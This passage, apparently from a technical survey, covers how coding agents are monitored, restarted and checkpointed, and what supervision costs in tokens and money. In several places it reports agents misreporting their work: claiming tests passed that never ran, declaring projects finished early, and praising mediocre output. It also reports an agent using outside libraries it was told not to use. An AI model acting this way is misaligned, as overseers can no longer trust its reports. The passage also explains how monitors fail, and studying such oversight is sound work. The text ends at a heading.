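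The gain was smaller with the two other workers, at most 4.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 3.0 for Gemma4-31B. The two studies agree that cold restarts help little. But the new session also received a fresh budget, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues made both attempts share one limit, so the 71.8% does not prove that a restart uses tokens better than a longer single run. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the test covered only 100 tasks from one benchmark.

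Continuing a run with advice from a monitor can also do harm. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested SWE-PRM on the same tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor. Its feedback raised the resolve rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points, about as much as a restart with the old edits did, but lowered the rate of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2 points. They suggest that frequent messages disrupt a strong worker's reasoning.

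### When saved code doesn't help

Old edits are useful only if they contain part of the solution. In the shop example, they would all be changes to invoice.py, so a new worker that applied them would start from the wrong diagnosis.

Jain and Vedam tested a restart that kept the old code. They used four tasks on which Luna had succeeded in only one of 40 earlier attempts. After the worker sent three invalid tool calls in a row, the harness cleared the conversation, left every edit in place and supplied the bug report with a short summary of the changed files. None of the 20 runs with the reset succeeded, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 56.7%. The reset stopped the invalid calls from ending the runs, but the workers then carried on until the budget ran out.

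This result is consistent with the gain from optional edits, because Luna, unlike Qwen3.6-27B, couldn't discard its edits. The tasks may also have been too hard for Luna either way. The researchers also let Luna start each task from clean code and gave it all the failed repairs for that task, labelled as failures. It solved none of the four tasks, though it had only 12 calls for each.

A harness can avoid some of this uncertainty by saving only states that have passed a check. *HerAgent* (2026) describes a system that does this when installing the software a project needs to run. The system divides the installation into blocks and saves a checkpoint after each block that passes. If a block fails, the agent first tries to repair it, then replays the repaired block from the last checkpoint to check that the repair works from a clean state. It returns to an earlier checkpoint only if the evidence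 suggests an earlier block is at fault. A bug fix is harder to divide this way because the tests may keep failing until the whole fix is in place. In the shop run, for example, the harness would have saved no new checkpoint before the worker changed pricing.py.

### Runs that have already succeeded

A monitor may also flag a run in which the code is already correct. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. If the code first passes at step *F* and the worker stops at step *S*, the share of the run that comes after the solution is (S − F)/S. If the shop's worker corrected pricing.py at step 18 and stopped at step 30, that share would be 40%.

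In solved runs on SWE-bench Verified, the median share of steps that came after the worker had a finished solution was 35% for Qwen3-Coder, 36% for GPT-6 Luna, 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 60% for Laguna-XS.2. The workers spent most of these steps on tests, other checks and further reading of the code. A monitor could mistake a long series of tests without an edit for a stalled run. Such a series might, for example, trigger LivePlan's rule against seven consecutive steps in one phase. A cold restart would then discard a finished solution. Some of the old edits in the successful runs flagged by the monitor of Wang, Lyu and colleagues may likewise have been correct already, which may be one reason why keeping the old edits protected so many of those runs.

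Cim and colleagues calculate that stopping at the first correct version would save all the later steps without losing a solved task. No real monitor can do that, because it has no access to the hidden tests, and the worker needs some checks to find out whether it has finished. They also report that, among runs that reached a correct version at some point, the first edit to the source code was already correct in 38% to 82%, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures leave out runs that never reached a correct version, so they don't justify stopping after the first edit.

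Continuing a run is also risky, because the worker may break code that works. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version, the worker later broke it and submitted a wrong one. But in every setting with reported figures, workers more often broke a correct solution and then repaired it. With Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Multilingual, the worker repaired the solution it had broken in 31% of the runs and failed to do so in 8%. A monitor that restarted a run as soon as a test began to fail would therefore interrupt many workers that were about to recover.

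Restoring an earlier version of the code fixes such damage with less work than a restart. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 914 failed SWE-agent runs in which the worker had edited the right functions but submitted a wrong repair. In 97 of them, the worker had overwritten or damaged an earlier edit that resembled the reference solution. The resemblance was often loose, but five of the edits were identical to the reference, and all five passed the benchmark's tests when the researchers restored them.

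Kim and colleagues propose that the harness save an edit whenever the code passes the project's existing tests. Their experiment does not show that this would work in a live run, because they found the five edits by comparing them with the reference solution. The existing tests can also pass while the bug remains, so a harness that relied on them could restore the wrong version.

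## How are checking and fresh starts used in projects that last days or weeks?

The restart experiments used bug reports, most of which a worker can resolve in one session. Building a browser or a compiler takes repeated summaries or new sessions, even when nothing has gone wrong. The best-known projects of this size come mostly from companies that sell the models or the tools. They show what such loops can build, but because they rarely include a control run, they usually don't show how much the checks or fresh starts contributed.

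### A script that starts the same session again and again

The simplest loop has no monitor at all. The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, named it after an eager but dim boy in *The Simpsons*. He published it in July 2025, according to HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*. In its purest form it is one line of shell script:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

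The script sends a file of instructions to Claude Code, waits for the session to end, and then sends the same file to a new session. It repeats this until someone stops it. Each session begins with an empty conversation, but the code from earlier sessions is still on the disk. Because these restarts with saved state happen on schedule, nobody has to work out whether or where a run went wrong, a task that the judges in Shen and colleagues' study did badly.

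Huntley used the loop to build a programming language called CURSED. In every session, the worker read the language's specifications and fix_plan.md, a prioritized to-do list. It chose the most important item, searched the code for any existing work on it, wrote the missing part and ran the tests for that part. If they passed, it updated the list and saved everything in Git, a program that stores each version of the code with a message about the change. Another file contained instructions for compiling and running the project, and the worker added to it when, for example, it found the right command after trying several wrong ones. Huntley also had the worker write down why each test existed, so that in later sessions it could judge whether to repair a failing test or delete it.

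He advises giving each session only one item, at least until the project is running well, because he finds that results get worse as the context fills. The model then has to reread the specifications in every session, which he concedes is wasteful.

*Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a version by the developer Ryan Carson that also logs every attempt, including failures. If a worker saves only code that passes its tests, the version history omits the approaches it abandoned, but the next session can find them in the log and avoid them. Carson's script also stops by itself when every task on the list has passed or after a set number of sessions.

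Fresh sessions don't remove a mistake in the saved files. Huntley noticed only after a month that his specification gave one keyword two conflicting meanings. Every new session had read the same faulty file, and a lot of work was lost. In another common failure, the worker's search missed an existing feature, so the worker wrote it again. Huntley added a warning about this to the instructions. When the to-do list became unreliable, he deleted it and ran a session to compare the code with the specifications and write a new list.

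In practice, Huntley was the monitor. He watched the output for recurring problems and changed the instructions to correct them. Some mornings he found code that no longer compiled, and had to choose between returning to an earlier version and writing new prompts to rescue the current one. Once, the error messages filled Claude's whole context, so he gave them to Google's Gemini and had it write a repair plan. He says the technique needs an experienced engineer, expects it to get a new project about 90% finished, and would not use it on an existing codebase. A loop without a stopping condition can also keep running after the useful work is done. HumanLayer reports that Huntley calls this "overbaking", and gives the example of a project that ended up with support for post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers.

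### Goal modes

Makers of coding tools have since added loops with a stopping condition. Anthropic released a Ralph plugin in December 2025, according to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*. It uses a stop hook, a check that runs whenever the model tries to finish. The hook continues the same session instead of opening a new one, and Huntley's page links to a video on why the plugin "isn't it". OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex on 30 April 2026, according to Vaughan's *The /goal Command and the Verification Problem* (2026), and Claude Code got a command of the same name on 11 May, according to Inventive HQ. Both commands also continue an existing session, so they persist as Ralph does but without its fresh starts.

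In both tools, the user writes a condition that serves as both the worker's instruction and the test of whether it has finished. For the shop, this might be "the discount test passes and no test file has changed". The tools differ in who checks whether the condition is met.

In Claude Code, a second, smaller model does. Anthropic's documentation describes three possible verdicts after each turn:

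- "Not yet met" starts another turn, and the worker receives the evaluator's reason as guidance.
- "Met" ends the loop and records the goal as achieved.
- "Impossible" ends it and records a failure.

The evaluator reads the conversation but can't open files or run commands, so Anthropic recommends conditions that the worker's own output can demonstrate. A user can limit the loop with a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". The harness also returns control to the user if the worker goes several turns without using a tool, and it postpones the evaluation while a background task is still running. If background work has held up the goal for 30 minutes, the harness tells the worker to check the running tasks and stop any that are stuck.

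Codex relies on the worker, with no independent check, to decide whether a goal is complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that the harness can prompt the worker to continue after a turn. The prompt requires the worker to compare the goal with concrete evidence, such as test results and changed files, before marking it complete. The worker can't pause or clear a goal itself, and when the token budget runs out, it has to stop and summarise what remains. If a continuation turn contains no tool call, the harness does not start another. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, calls the feature OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop and says it seems to consist mainly of two prompts added at the end of a turn.

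Each design has a weakness. Claude Code's evaluator is separate from the worker but relies on the worker's record. If the shop's worker never ran the test but wrote that it had passed, the evaluator could accept the claim. Zhao and colleagues often found this kind of fabrication in failed runs. Codex can run the test again, but the model doing the audit has the same mistaken diagnosis in its context. When a command can settle the matter, Claude Code users can avoid both problems by writing a stop hook that runs a script instead of asking a model. Neither company's guide gives figures on how often its check is right.

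OpenAI nevertheless tells users to treat a goal as a background task that they "don't need to monitor". Vaughan is more cautious, because the longer an agent runs alone, the harder it is to verify what it did. In *Codex CLI /goal* (2026), Vaughan also described a fault, unresolved in May, in which Codex could stop adding its continuation prompt after summarising the context, so the worker carried on without the reminder of its goal. OpenAI may have fixed this since, but at the time Vaughan advised users to break a large goal into smaller ones, much as Huntley does.

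### Cursor's planners, workers and judge

One agent working through a list is slow. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor, tried to build a web browser with hundreds of agents at once. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* described the system in January 2026. *Towards self-driving codebases*, also by Lin, gives more of its history, including the designs that failed.

Lin began with a single agent, Claude Opus 4.5. It wrote a plan for a browser, and he kept telling it to continue. It lost track of the work, got stuck on details and repeatedly reported success when it was far from finished.

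Next Lin ran many agents of equal rank. They coordinated through a shared file that listed who was doing what, and a lock allowed only one agent at a time to change the file. Agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it or edited the file without it. Twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three, because most were waiting for the lock. Lin then removed the lock and had the system reject a change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but it exposed a worse problem. With no agent responsible for the whole project, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts, so the code kept changing without much progress.

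Dividing the roles solved most of this. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and each worker completed one task, ignoring the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether another was needed, and each new cycle started fresh. Lin considered periodic fresh starts necessary to counter drift and "tunnel vision", in which an agent pursues one part of the problem and neglects the others. The judge's verdict was much coarser than a monitor's in Cadence, since it covered the whole project and came only after the work was done.

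That timing was a drawback because each cycle lasted as long as its slowest worker, and an agent heading in the wrong direction could not correct itself until the next one. Lin therefore merged planning and supervision into a single agent that ran continuously, and removed the judge because agents seemed reasonably good at completing their instructions. To keep this agent from drifting, he had it regularly rewrite its notes instead of adding to them, summarise its context when it was full and question its assumptions. It still stopped assigning work, did tasks itself and claimed to be finished before it was. Lin blames the number of jobs it had, including judging whether the loop was done.

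The final design has planners, which can create further planners for parts of the project, and workers, which each have their own copy of the code. A worker ends its task with a report of what it did, any possible problems and where it departed from the plan. In place of a judge, the planner that requested the work reads this report and decides what to do next.

Lin's two accounts make it hard to tell how much the judge mattered. In the first, he presents the browser as a test of the system with a judge, while in the second, he reports the week-long run after describing the design without one. Premature claims of completion returned after he removed the judge, but he had changed several other things at the same time.

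Lin also found that strict checking could stop a large group of agents. When every saved change had to be free of errors, one typing mistake held up the whole system, and many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it. An agent that inspected and combined everyone's changes also became a bottleneck. Lin removed it and accepted a small, steady rate of errors, with a final round of repairs before any release. This trade-off is specific to parallel work, because when one agent works alone, a failed check delays only that agent.

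### What the browser could do

The agents ran for about a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Readers outside Cursor were sceptical at first. Willison (2026) recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the automatic checks on the project's public code were failing and that it had no instructions for building the browser. Cursor fixed this within days, and Willison then built the browser and opened two pages. Google's home page was mostly right, but its buttons were badly styled and one had a huge plus sign beside it. His own site was legible but repeated a quotation mark in the wrong places. He was impressed, and he took the glitches as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

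His test shows that the program ran, but he did not assess whether anyone could maintain a million lines of such code. Cursor's chief executive wrote that the browser "kind of works", and one of the company's engineers said in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) that he would not replace Chrome with it. Lin later admitted that the agents had used some outside code libraries in a project they were supposed to write from scratch. He attributes this to an oversight in the instructions.

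The phrase "without human intervention" applies only within a run. Lin reports that the system needed no help once it had started, but people rewrote the instructions between runs to correct problems the agents had not fixed. The first version of the browser had a structure that could not grow into a full browser, and the agents did not control processor and memory use well until Lin added explicit limits and tools for managing it.

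The same January account describes how agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own editor, which people already used, from one interface framework to another. They added 266,000 lines and deleted 193,000. The new code passed the automatic checks but still needed careful human review.

### A comparison between two versions

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published by Cursor in July 2026, describes a test that was closer to an experiment. Lin gave an old and a new version of the system the same task and models, and four hours each. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual, without access to its source code or the internet. They did not know that Lin would grade them on a hidden set of millions of database queries.

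After four hours, the new version had answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, depending on the models, while the old version had answered between 11% and 77%. The difference was greatest with Grok 4.5. Its agents produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits under the old version, and Lin paused the run before it reached two hours. The new version had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours.

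The new system had several kinds of reviewer. Some read a worker's full record, some only its output and some only the code, on the theory that reviewers with different information make different mistakes. Lin suspects that this contributed a lot to the quality. The test can't show whether it did, because the new version also had a different version-control system, shared design documents, a neutral agent to settle conflicting edits and a notebook that the agents maintained for their successors. The effect of the notebook, the part most like the progress files in a Ralph loop, is uncertain for the same reason.

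The price depended heavily on the choice of models. A run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, while a run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's own cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as worker cost $1,339. Every combination of models under the new version eventually passed the whole test set.

The comparison is between two groups of agents, so it does not show that a group does better than one agent. Lin also ran Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 alone on the task, but graded those runs only informally and draws no conclusion about their quality. dsebastien, in *Cursor Agent Swarms*, adds that Cursor was testing its own product and that SQLite has an unusually good test suite.

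### Anthropic's progress files and separate evaluator

Anthropic instead started with one worker at a time. In its first harness, which ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* dates to November 2025, an opening session prepared the project by writing a list of features, often more than 200, and a script to start the program and run basic tests. Each later session worked on one feature and left notes for the next. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* calls the combination of a progress file and the Git history the key to letting a new session quickly see where the work stands.

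According to ericfode in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a new session would see how much already existed and declare the whole project finished. The feature list addressed this problem, which the notes could have made worse, by showing which features were unfinished. Workers also marked features as complete after testing small pieces of code, without trying the features as a user would.

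In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) used a separate evaluator to address this second failure. He had found at Anthropic that agents praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient, but he found it much easier to make an evaluator sceptical than to make a worker critical of its own work.

His harness had three agents. A planner expanded a request of a few sentences into a full specification. The worker, which he calls the generator, then built one feature at a time. Before writing any code, it agreed with the evaluator on what would count as finished. For one stage of the project, a level editor for a video game, they agreed on 27 criteria. The evaluator then opened the running program in a browser, clicked through it and graded it. If any grade fell below its threshold, the worker received a detailed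 report of the faults and had to try again. This evaluator inspected the program directly, while the one in Claude Code's goal mode depends on what the worker shows it.

The evaluator needed a lot of human work before it was useful. At first it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the program. Its testing was also superficial. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before he found the grading reasonable.

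To compare a single agent with the full harness, he gave both the same request, for a program to make simple video games. He later ran a simplified harness with a newer model on a request for a music production program.

| Run | Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, one agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Game maker, full harness | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 |
| Music program, simplified harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 hours | $124 |

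The single agent's program looked right, but its games did not respond to the player. The harness produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although a wall he couldn't jump over blocked his way. The harness also built features that the single agent never attempted, because the planner had expanded one sentence into a 16-feature specification.

This test compares only one run of each kind, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The harness run had a planner as well as an evaluator and spent 22 times as much money, so the comparison can't show what the evaluator added. The single agent also stopped after 20 minutes, and nobody told it to spend the remaining $191 on testing its work. The evaluator's logs are better evidence of its effect because they record specific faults that the worker then had to repair.

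### What became unnecessary with stronger models

Anthropic's harness had started each session afresh because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when its context seemed nearly full, and summarizing the conversation did not fix this. Rajasekaran found that the problem was mostly gone in Opus 4.5, so he dropped the fresh starts and ran each agent in one continuous session with automatic summaries.

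Lin, however, reports that Opus 4.5 stopped early and took shortcuts, and he preferred GPT-5.2 for long runs. The two accounts are compatible, since Rajasekaran compared Opus with an older Claude model, while Lin compared it with GPT-5.2 on a much larger project. But they show that a developer can't decide whether to keep fresh starts just by knowing which model is used. Restarts also gave mixed results on measured tasks.

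Rajasekaran also wanted to make the harness simpler and cheaper. He first cut it back drastically, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which missing part was responsible, so he then removed one part at a time. Opus 4.6 was released during this work, which gave him another reason to simplify. According to Anthropic's account of the later runs, the worker no longer needed the division into stages because it could now build for over two hours without it. He kept the planner because the worker attempted too little without one. He also kept the evaluator, but it now inspected the program only after the worker had finished a full build.

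The evaluator still found serious gaps in the music program. Users could not drag a clip of sound along the timeline, and the record button switched on and off without recording anything. However, Rajasekaran judged the evaluator unnecessary on tasks that Opus 4.6 could handle alone. He concludes that it is worth using only when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably by itself. This fits the finding that stronger workers gained less from Cadence.

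Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that every harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date. In the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, Max Kanat-Alexander suggests that looping may have been a temporary hack until harnesses could do the same from a single prompt. Goal modes partly support his view because they remove the need for an outer script, but they still contain a loop and a check.

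### A compiler checked by tests

Anthropic's largest published example shows how much a loop can accomplish when ordinary programs do the checking. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The article reproduces the endless shell loop that each copy worked in, which is much like Huntley's. The work took two weeks, according to *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*.

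The agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000, or roughly $10 per session. They wrote 100,000 lines of code that can compile version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor. If the 16 agents shared the sessions equally, each started afresh about 125 times. Carlini didn't compare them with agents that kept one continuous session, so the project doesn't show whether that many fresh starts helped.

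sahilds1 (2026), in *Link*, notes that Carlini had to design the tests, environment and feedback that allowed the agents to keep working without his direction. *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes* emphasises that the tests had to be nearly perfect. An agent running in an endless loop will keep working towards whatever passes the tests, so a gap in them would have misled all 16 agents at once.

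A compiler suits this approach because anyone can check it by compiling existing programs and running them. The agents' compiler can compile Linux, SQLite and two other large databases. It also has faults that Carlini tried and failed to fix, such as the lack of a component for 16-bit code. Such tests are less useful for judging whether the code is well designed, which still took a human expert. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the compiler and was generally impressed. Willison takes the review to mean that the design and long-term care of code become more important when agents write it.

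## What does supervision cost in tokens, money and time?

The prices of Cursor's and Anthropic's projects do not show how much of the money was spent on checking. A simple calculation can give a rough estimate, because the model reads nearly all the tokens in a coding session and writes very few. Mangus (2026), in *Your coding agent budget pays for context, not code*, analysed 112 sessions in which agents repeated past changes to a real software project. Claude Code read about 198 tokens for every token it wrote, and Codex read about 134. The ratios are high because an agent rereads its whole context, which keeps growing, before each action (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *DigDig*, 2026).

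### How the reading adds up

Suppose a run has *n* steps and each step adds *d* tokens to the context. The worker reads *d* tokens at the first step, 2*d* at the next and *nd* at the last:

d + 2d + … + nd ≈ dn²/2

A run of 400 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens, would require reading about 80 million tokens in total. This total grows with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long needs about four times as much reading. The context would hold 400,000 tokens by the last step, but many harnesses would summarise it before then, which would lower the total.

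A monitor that rereads the whole record every *k* steps reads *kd* tokens at its first inspection, 2*kd* at its second and so on:

kd + 2kd + … + nd ≈ dn²/(2k)

A monitor that rereads the whole record every five steps reads about 16 million tokens, a fifth of what the worker reads. A monitor that reads only the steps since its last inspection reads each step once, for a total of *dn*, or 0.4 million tokens. Wink gives its monitor the whole record, while Cadence gives its monitor only the recent steps. Halving the interval between inspections would double the number of tokens read in a design like Wink's, but in one like Cadence's it would add little except another copy of the monitor's instructions at each extra inspection.

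The monitor's advice also adds to the tokens the worker reads. If each of the 80 inspections adds a 200-token message to the worker's context, the worker rereads every message at every later step, for a total of about 3.2 million tokens, eight times what the cheaper monitor reads in the whole run. A monitor that sends a message only when something is wrong therefore reduces this rereading as well as its own output.

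Fresh sessions reduce the number of tokens the worker reads because they keep the context short. Ten sessions of 40 steps read about 0.8 million tokens each, or 8 million in total, compared with 80 million for one 400-step session. But each new session also has to load notes and code about the project. If these take up 20,000 tokens and the worker rereads them at every step, they add 800,000 tokens per session, or 8 million across all ten. The total is then 16 million, a fifth of what the single session reads. The saving would disappear only if each session had to load about 180,000 tokens.

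A cold restart saves less because the abandoned run has already cost money. In the sessions Mangus analysed, 46% of the money was spent before the first code edit. If a harness stopped such a session just after that edit and restarted with nothing saved, the new worker would probably have to spend most of that money again. The sessions averaged only 4.2 minutes, so the share could be quite different in a run of several hours. Dosu, which published the analysis, sells a product for coding agents, so it has an interest in showing that they spend too much on exploring the codebase.

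### Cached text and dearer models

Token counts alone don't determine the bill, because providers charge less for text that a model has recently read. They store the model's intermediate results in a cache, so the model doesn't have to process the same opening text again. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, write the cost of a task as

C = w_u N_u + w_c N_c + w_o N_o + H

Here N_u is the number of input tokens at full price, N_c the number read from the cache and N_o the number of output tokens. Each *w* is the price of the corresponding kind of token. *H* is the same sum for any additional model calls, such as a monitor's.

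Writing text to the cache costs 10 to 20 times as much as reading it back, according to akulakov's *Token Savings in Practice*. The table assumes that rereading costs a tenth of the normal input price and ignores any surcharge for storing the text. Its last column gives the number of full-price tokens that would cost as much as the reading in the 400-step example.

| | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price |
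|---|---|---|
| Worker, one session | 80 million | 8.4 million |
| Worker, ten fresh sessions | 16 million | 2.1 million |
| Monitor, new steps only | 0.4 million | 0.4 million |
| Monitor, whole record, cached | 16 million | 2.0 million |
| Monitor, whole record, not cached | 16 million | 16 million |

The discount greatly reduces the worker's bill, but a monitor may not benefit from it. Two different models can't share a cache because each processes text in its own way. A monitor can build its own cache if every inspection begins with the same text, but providers delete cached text after a while, possibly before the next inspection. Without a cache, a monitor that reads a fifth as many tokens as the worker costs nearly twice as much as the worker, even if both models have the same list prices.

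Prices also differ between models. Willison (2026) gives list prices from the end of July for two cheap models that could serve as monitors. OpenAI's Luna cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5. With the same assumption about caching, the worker's reading in one long session would cost $1.67 with Luna and $8.36 with Haiku. The monitor would add the following:

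| What the monitor reads | Haiku monitoring Luna | Luna monitoring Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| New steps only | $0.40 | $0.08 |
| Whole record, cached | $1.96 | $0.39 |
| Whole record, not cached | $16.00 | $3.20 |

A monitor that runs on a more expensive model than its worker and rereads the whole record can therefore cost more than the worker, even with a cache. This matters because most of the successful monitors in experiments were stronger than their workers, and usually more expensive. Restricting what the monitor reads keeps the cost low even with an expensive model, but the monitor may then miss an early clue.

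Output makes up a larger share of the cost for such a light monitor than for a worker. If Haiku wrote 500 tokens at each of 80 inspections, its output would cost $0.20, half as much as its reading. If it reasoned for 2,000 tokens before each verdict, its output would cost $0.80, twice as much as its reading. In that case, inspecting less often would save more money than shortening the record it reads.

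### A supervisor that shortens what agents read

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested SupervisorAgent, which oversees a team of agents. Like LivePlan, it calls its model only when an ordinary program finds a reason to. The paper's main benchmark was GAIA, a set of questions that often require web searches and other tools.

The program calls the supervising model when there is an error message, a possible loop, or a tool result longer than 3,000 characters. The program checks for loops every eight steps and whenever an agent has made five identical tool calls in a row. When called, the supervisor can let the agent continue, add advice, replace the tool result with a corrected or shorter one, or have another agent check a fact.

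The supervisor's instructions tell it to weigh the downsides of interrupting an agent. If an agent has reached page 10 of a 13-page table, the supervisor should normally let it finish, even if a search would have been quicker from the start. In one test, an agent looking for a story on a dog-harness company's website kept paging down through the company's blog. The supervisor told it to search for the date of the story instead, and the agents found the answer. Without supervision, the agents had searched the wrong company's website and given up.

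With GPT-4.1 in every role, adding a supervisor cut average use from 527,760 to 371,120 tokens per question, or 29.7%, while the success rate stayed at 50.9%. The lower figure includes the supervisor's own use of about 57,000 tokens per question, or 15% of the total. On two sets of short programming problems, token use fell by 23.7% and 6.6%.

Much of the saving came from shortening long tool results rather than from correcting mistakes. When Lin and colleagues switched the shortening off, the saving fell to 16.0%. Shortening helps so much because an agent rereads a long web page at every later step. Switching off either error correction or the advice about loops lowered the success rate by two to three percentage points, or only four or five questions.

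The baseline also used a lot of tokens. A single agent from the same software library used 120,400 tokens per question and answered 40.0% correctly. The supervised team still used about three times as many tokens. Supervision can save more tokens in a team than with a single agent because the team's agents pass long reports to one another. In the dog-harness test, the supervisor cut one report from 47,902 characters to 1,438.

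Lin and colleagues counted tokens, not money. Suppose a supervisor cuts a tool result from 10,000 tokens to 1,000 before the agent reads it. The agent reads 9,000 fewer tokens at full price, but the supervisor has to read all 10,000 and write 1,000. If output costs five times as much as input, and rereading a token costs a tenth as much as reading it the first time, the supervisor saves money only after about seven more steps. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, object that developers usually judge such tools by how much text they remove rather than by whether they lower the bill.

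Shortening can also backfire if it removes something the agent needs. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* warns that the agent may then make more calls, which can raise the total cost of the task. Lin and colleagues found that removing too many clues, such as the structure of a web page, made an agent perform worse. These clues look like clutter, but they help the agent decide what to do next.

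### What failed runs cost

A monitor could save money by stopping runs that are going to fail, since failed runs tend to be long. Li and colleagues measured the cost of failed runs before building TokenEconomizer, an open-source plugin described in their Microsoft Research article, *Helping AI coding agents work smarter, for less* (2026). They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Ten runs (17%) failed but accounted for 32% of the spending, so a failed run cost on average about 2.4 times as much as a successful one.

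Even a perfect monitor that stopped every failing run at its first step would have saved less than a third of the money. A real monitor has to wait for signs of trouble, and the obvious signs are unreliable. An error message appeared more than once in nine of the ten failed runs, but also in 36 of the 50 successful ones. A fixed limit on length would not have worked either. Failed runs on Matplotlib averaged 45 turns, compared with 20 for successful ones, but on Sphinx, a program for writing documentation, the averages were 36 and 31.

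The worker can't be relied on to set its own token limit. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that leading models consistently underestimate how many tokens they will use, and that their estimates correlate only weakly to moderately with actual use. It also finds that accuracy often peaks at a moderate cost, so an expensive run is not necessarily getting closer to a solution.

TokenEconomizer sets its turn limit 25% above the number of turns that 90% of successful earlier runs on the same project stayed within. A program checks for repeated errors, many errors or a run over the limit, and calls a judging model only if it finds one of these. The judge receives a short digest of the last 24 actions, but not the task or the contents of any file. If it concludes with confidence that the worker is stuck, the worker gets a message suggesting a different approach. If the worker gets stuck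 again, the harness ends the run. The harness also ends any run that reaches 2.5 times the limit and meets a strict test for lack of progress, without needing the judge's verdict.

In one run on Sphinx, the worker had edited the same file 11 times in 18 turns without running a test. After the message pointed this out, the worker tested its change and solved the task in 31 turns, compared with 42 without the controller. On a task from xarray, a library for labelled data, the harness stopped a failing run after 25 turns, while the same worker left alone failed after 32. These are single runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

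This guard is only one of three parts. Another gives the worker short facts learned from earlier tasks, such as which command runs the project's tests. The third removes descriptions of tools the worker doesn't need. Claude Code loaded 23 tools at every turn, but the worker never used more than seven on any one project. On four Django tasks, the first request contained 42,000 to 46,000 tokens, including the tool descriptions. Rereading an opening of 44,000 tokens at each of 400 steps would add 17.6 million tokens, more than a monitor would add by rereading the whole record every five steps.

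Li and colleagues tested the parts separately and together on 277 SWE-bench tasks with Claude Code. The savings are net of the cost of TokenEconomizer's own model calls.

| | Claude Sonnet 5: saving | Resolve rate | Claude Opus 4.8: saving | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | – | 74.7% | – | 74.0% |
| Guard against loops | 7.1% | 76.2% | 5.4% | 72.6% |
| Facts about the project | 11.8% | 77.3% | 14.3% | 74.2% |
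| Fewer tools | 13.2% | 74.3% | 17.7% | 73.5% |
| All three | 23.6% | 76.0% | 30.9% | 73.0% |

The full system saved between 18.4% and 30.9% across all five combinations of agent and model tested. The guard, the system's only monitor, contributed the least to these savings. It still saved more than it used, largely because it called its judge only about once in every four tasks, whereas Cadence made almost six inspections per task. The guard had no clear effect on the resolve rate, which rose slightly with one model and fell slightly with the other.

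The guard also benefited from benchmark results that showed which earlier runs had succeeded, and it would not have these results in ordinary use. The researchers had chosen its settings in trials on the same six projects. Developers can save money without a controller by lowering the worker's reasoning effort from high to medium, which cut costs by 16.8% to 28.9% but lowered the resolve rate by 1.8 to 4.7 points.

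### Messages that wake another agent

A message from one agent to another may be short, but the agent that receives it has to reread its context before it can respond, and this can add up. In one team's account of its own spending, *Most of our Claude spend went on agents talking to each other* (SoluTerminal, 2026), 57% of the team's spending on Claude between 1 and 8 November 2026 went on turns that began with a message from another agent, and about 20% went on turns started by people. The median turn started by an agent had a context of about 500,000 tokens.

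If rereading costs a tenth of the full price, each such turn costs at least as much as 50,000 new tokens, however short the message. If the cache has expired, the rereading costs ten times as much. The team reported these figures itself, in weighted token units rather than dollars, and had its agents do the counting. The figures cover all messages between agents, not only supervision.

A monitor can avoid most of this cost by sending its advice just before a step the worker was going to take anyway. The cost comes from messages that wake an idle agent or start a conversation. SoluTerminal has removed one such exchange by having its agents get their share of the machine's capacity from an ordinary program instead of asking another agent. The team says it is too early to measure the saving.

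### How long the worker waits

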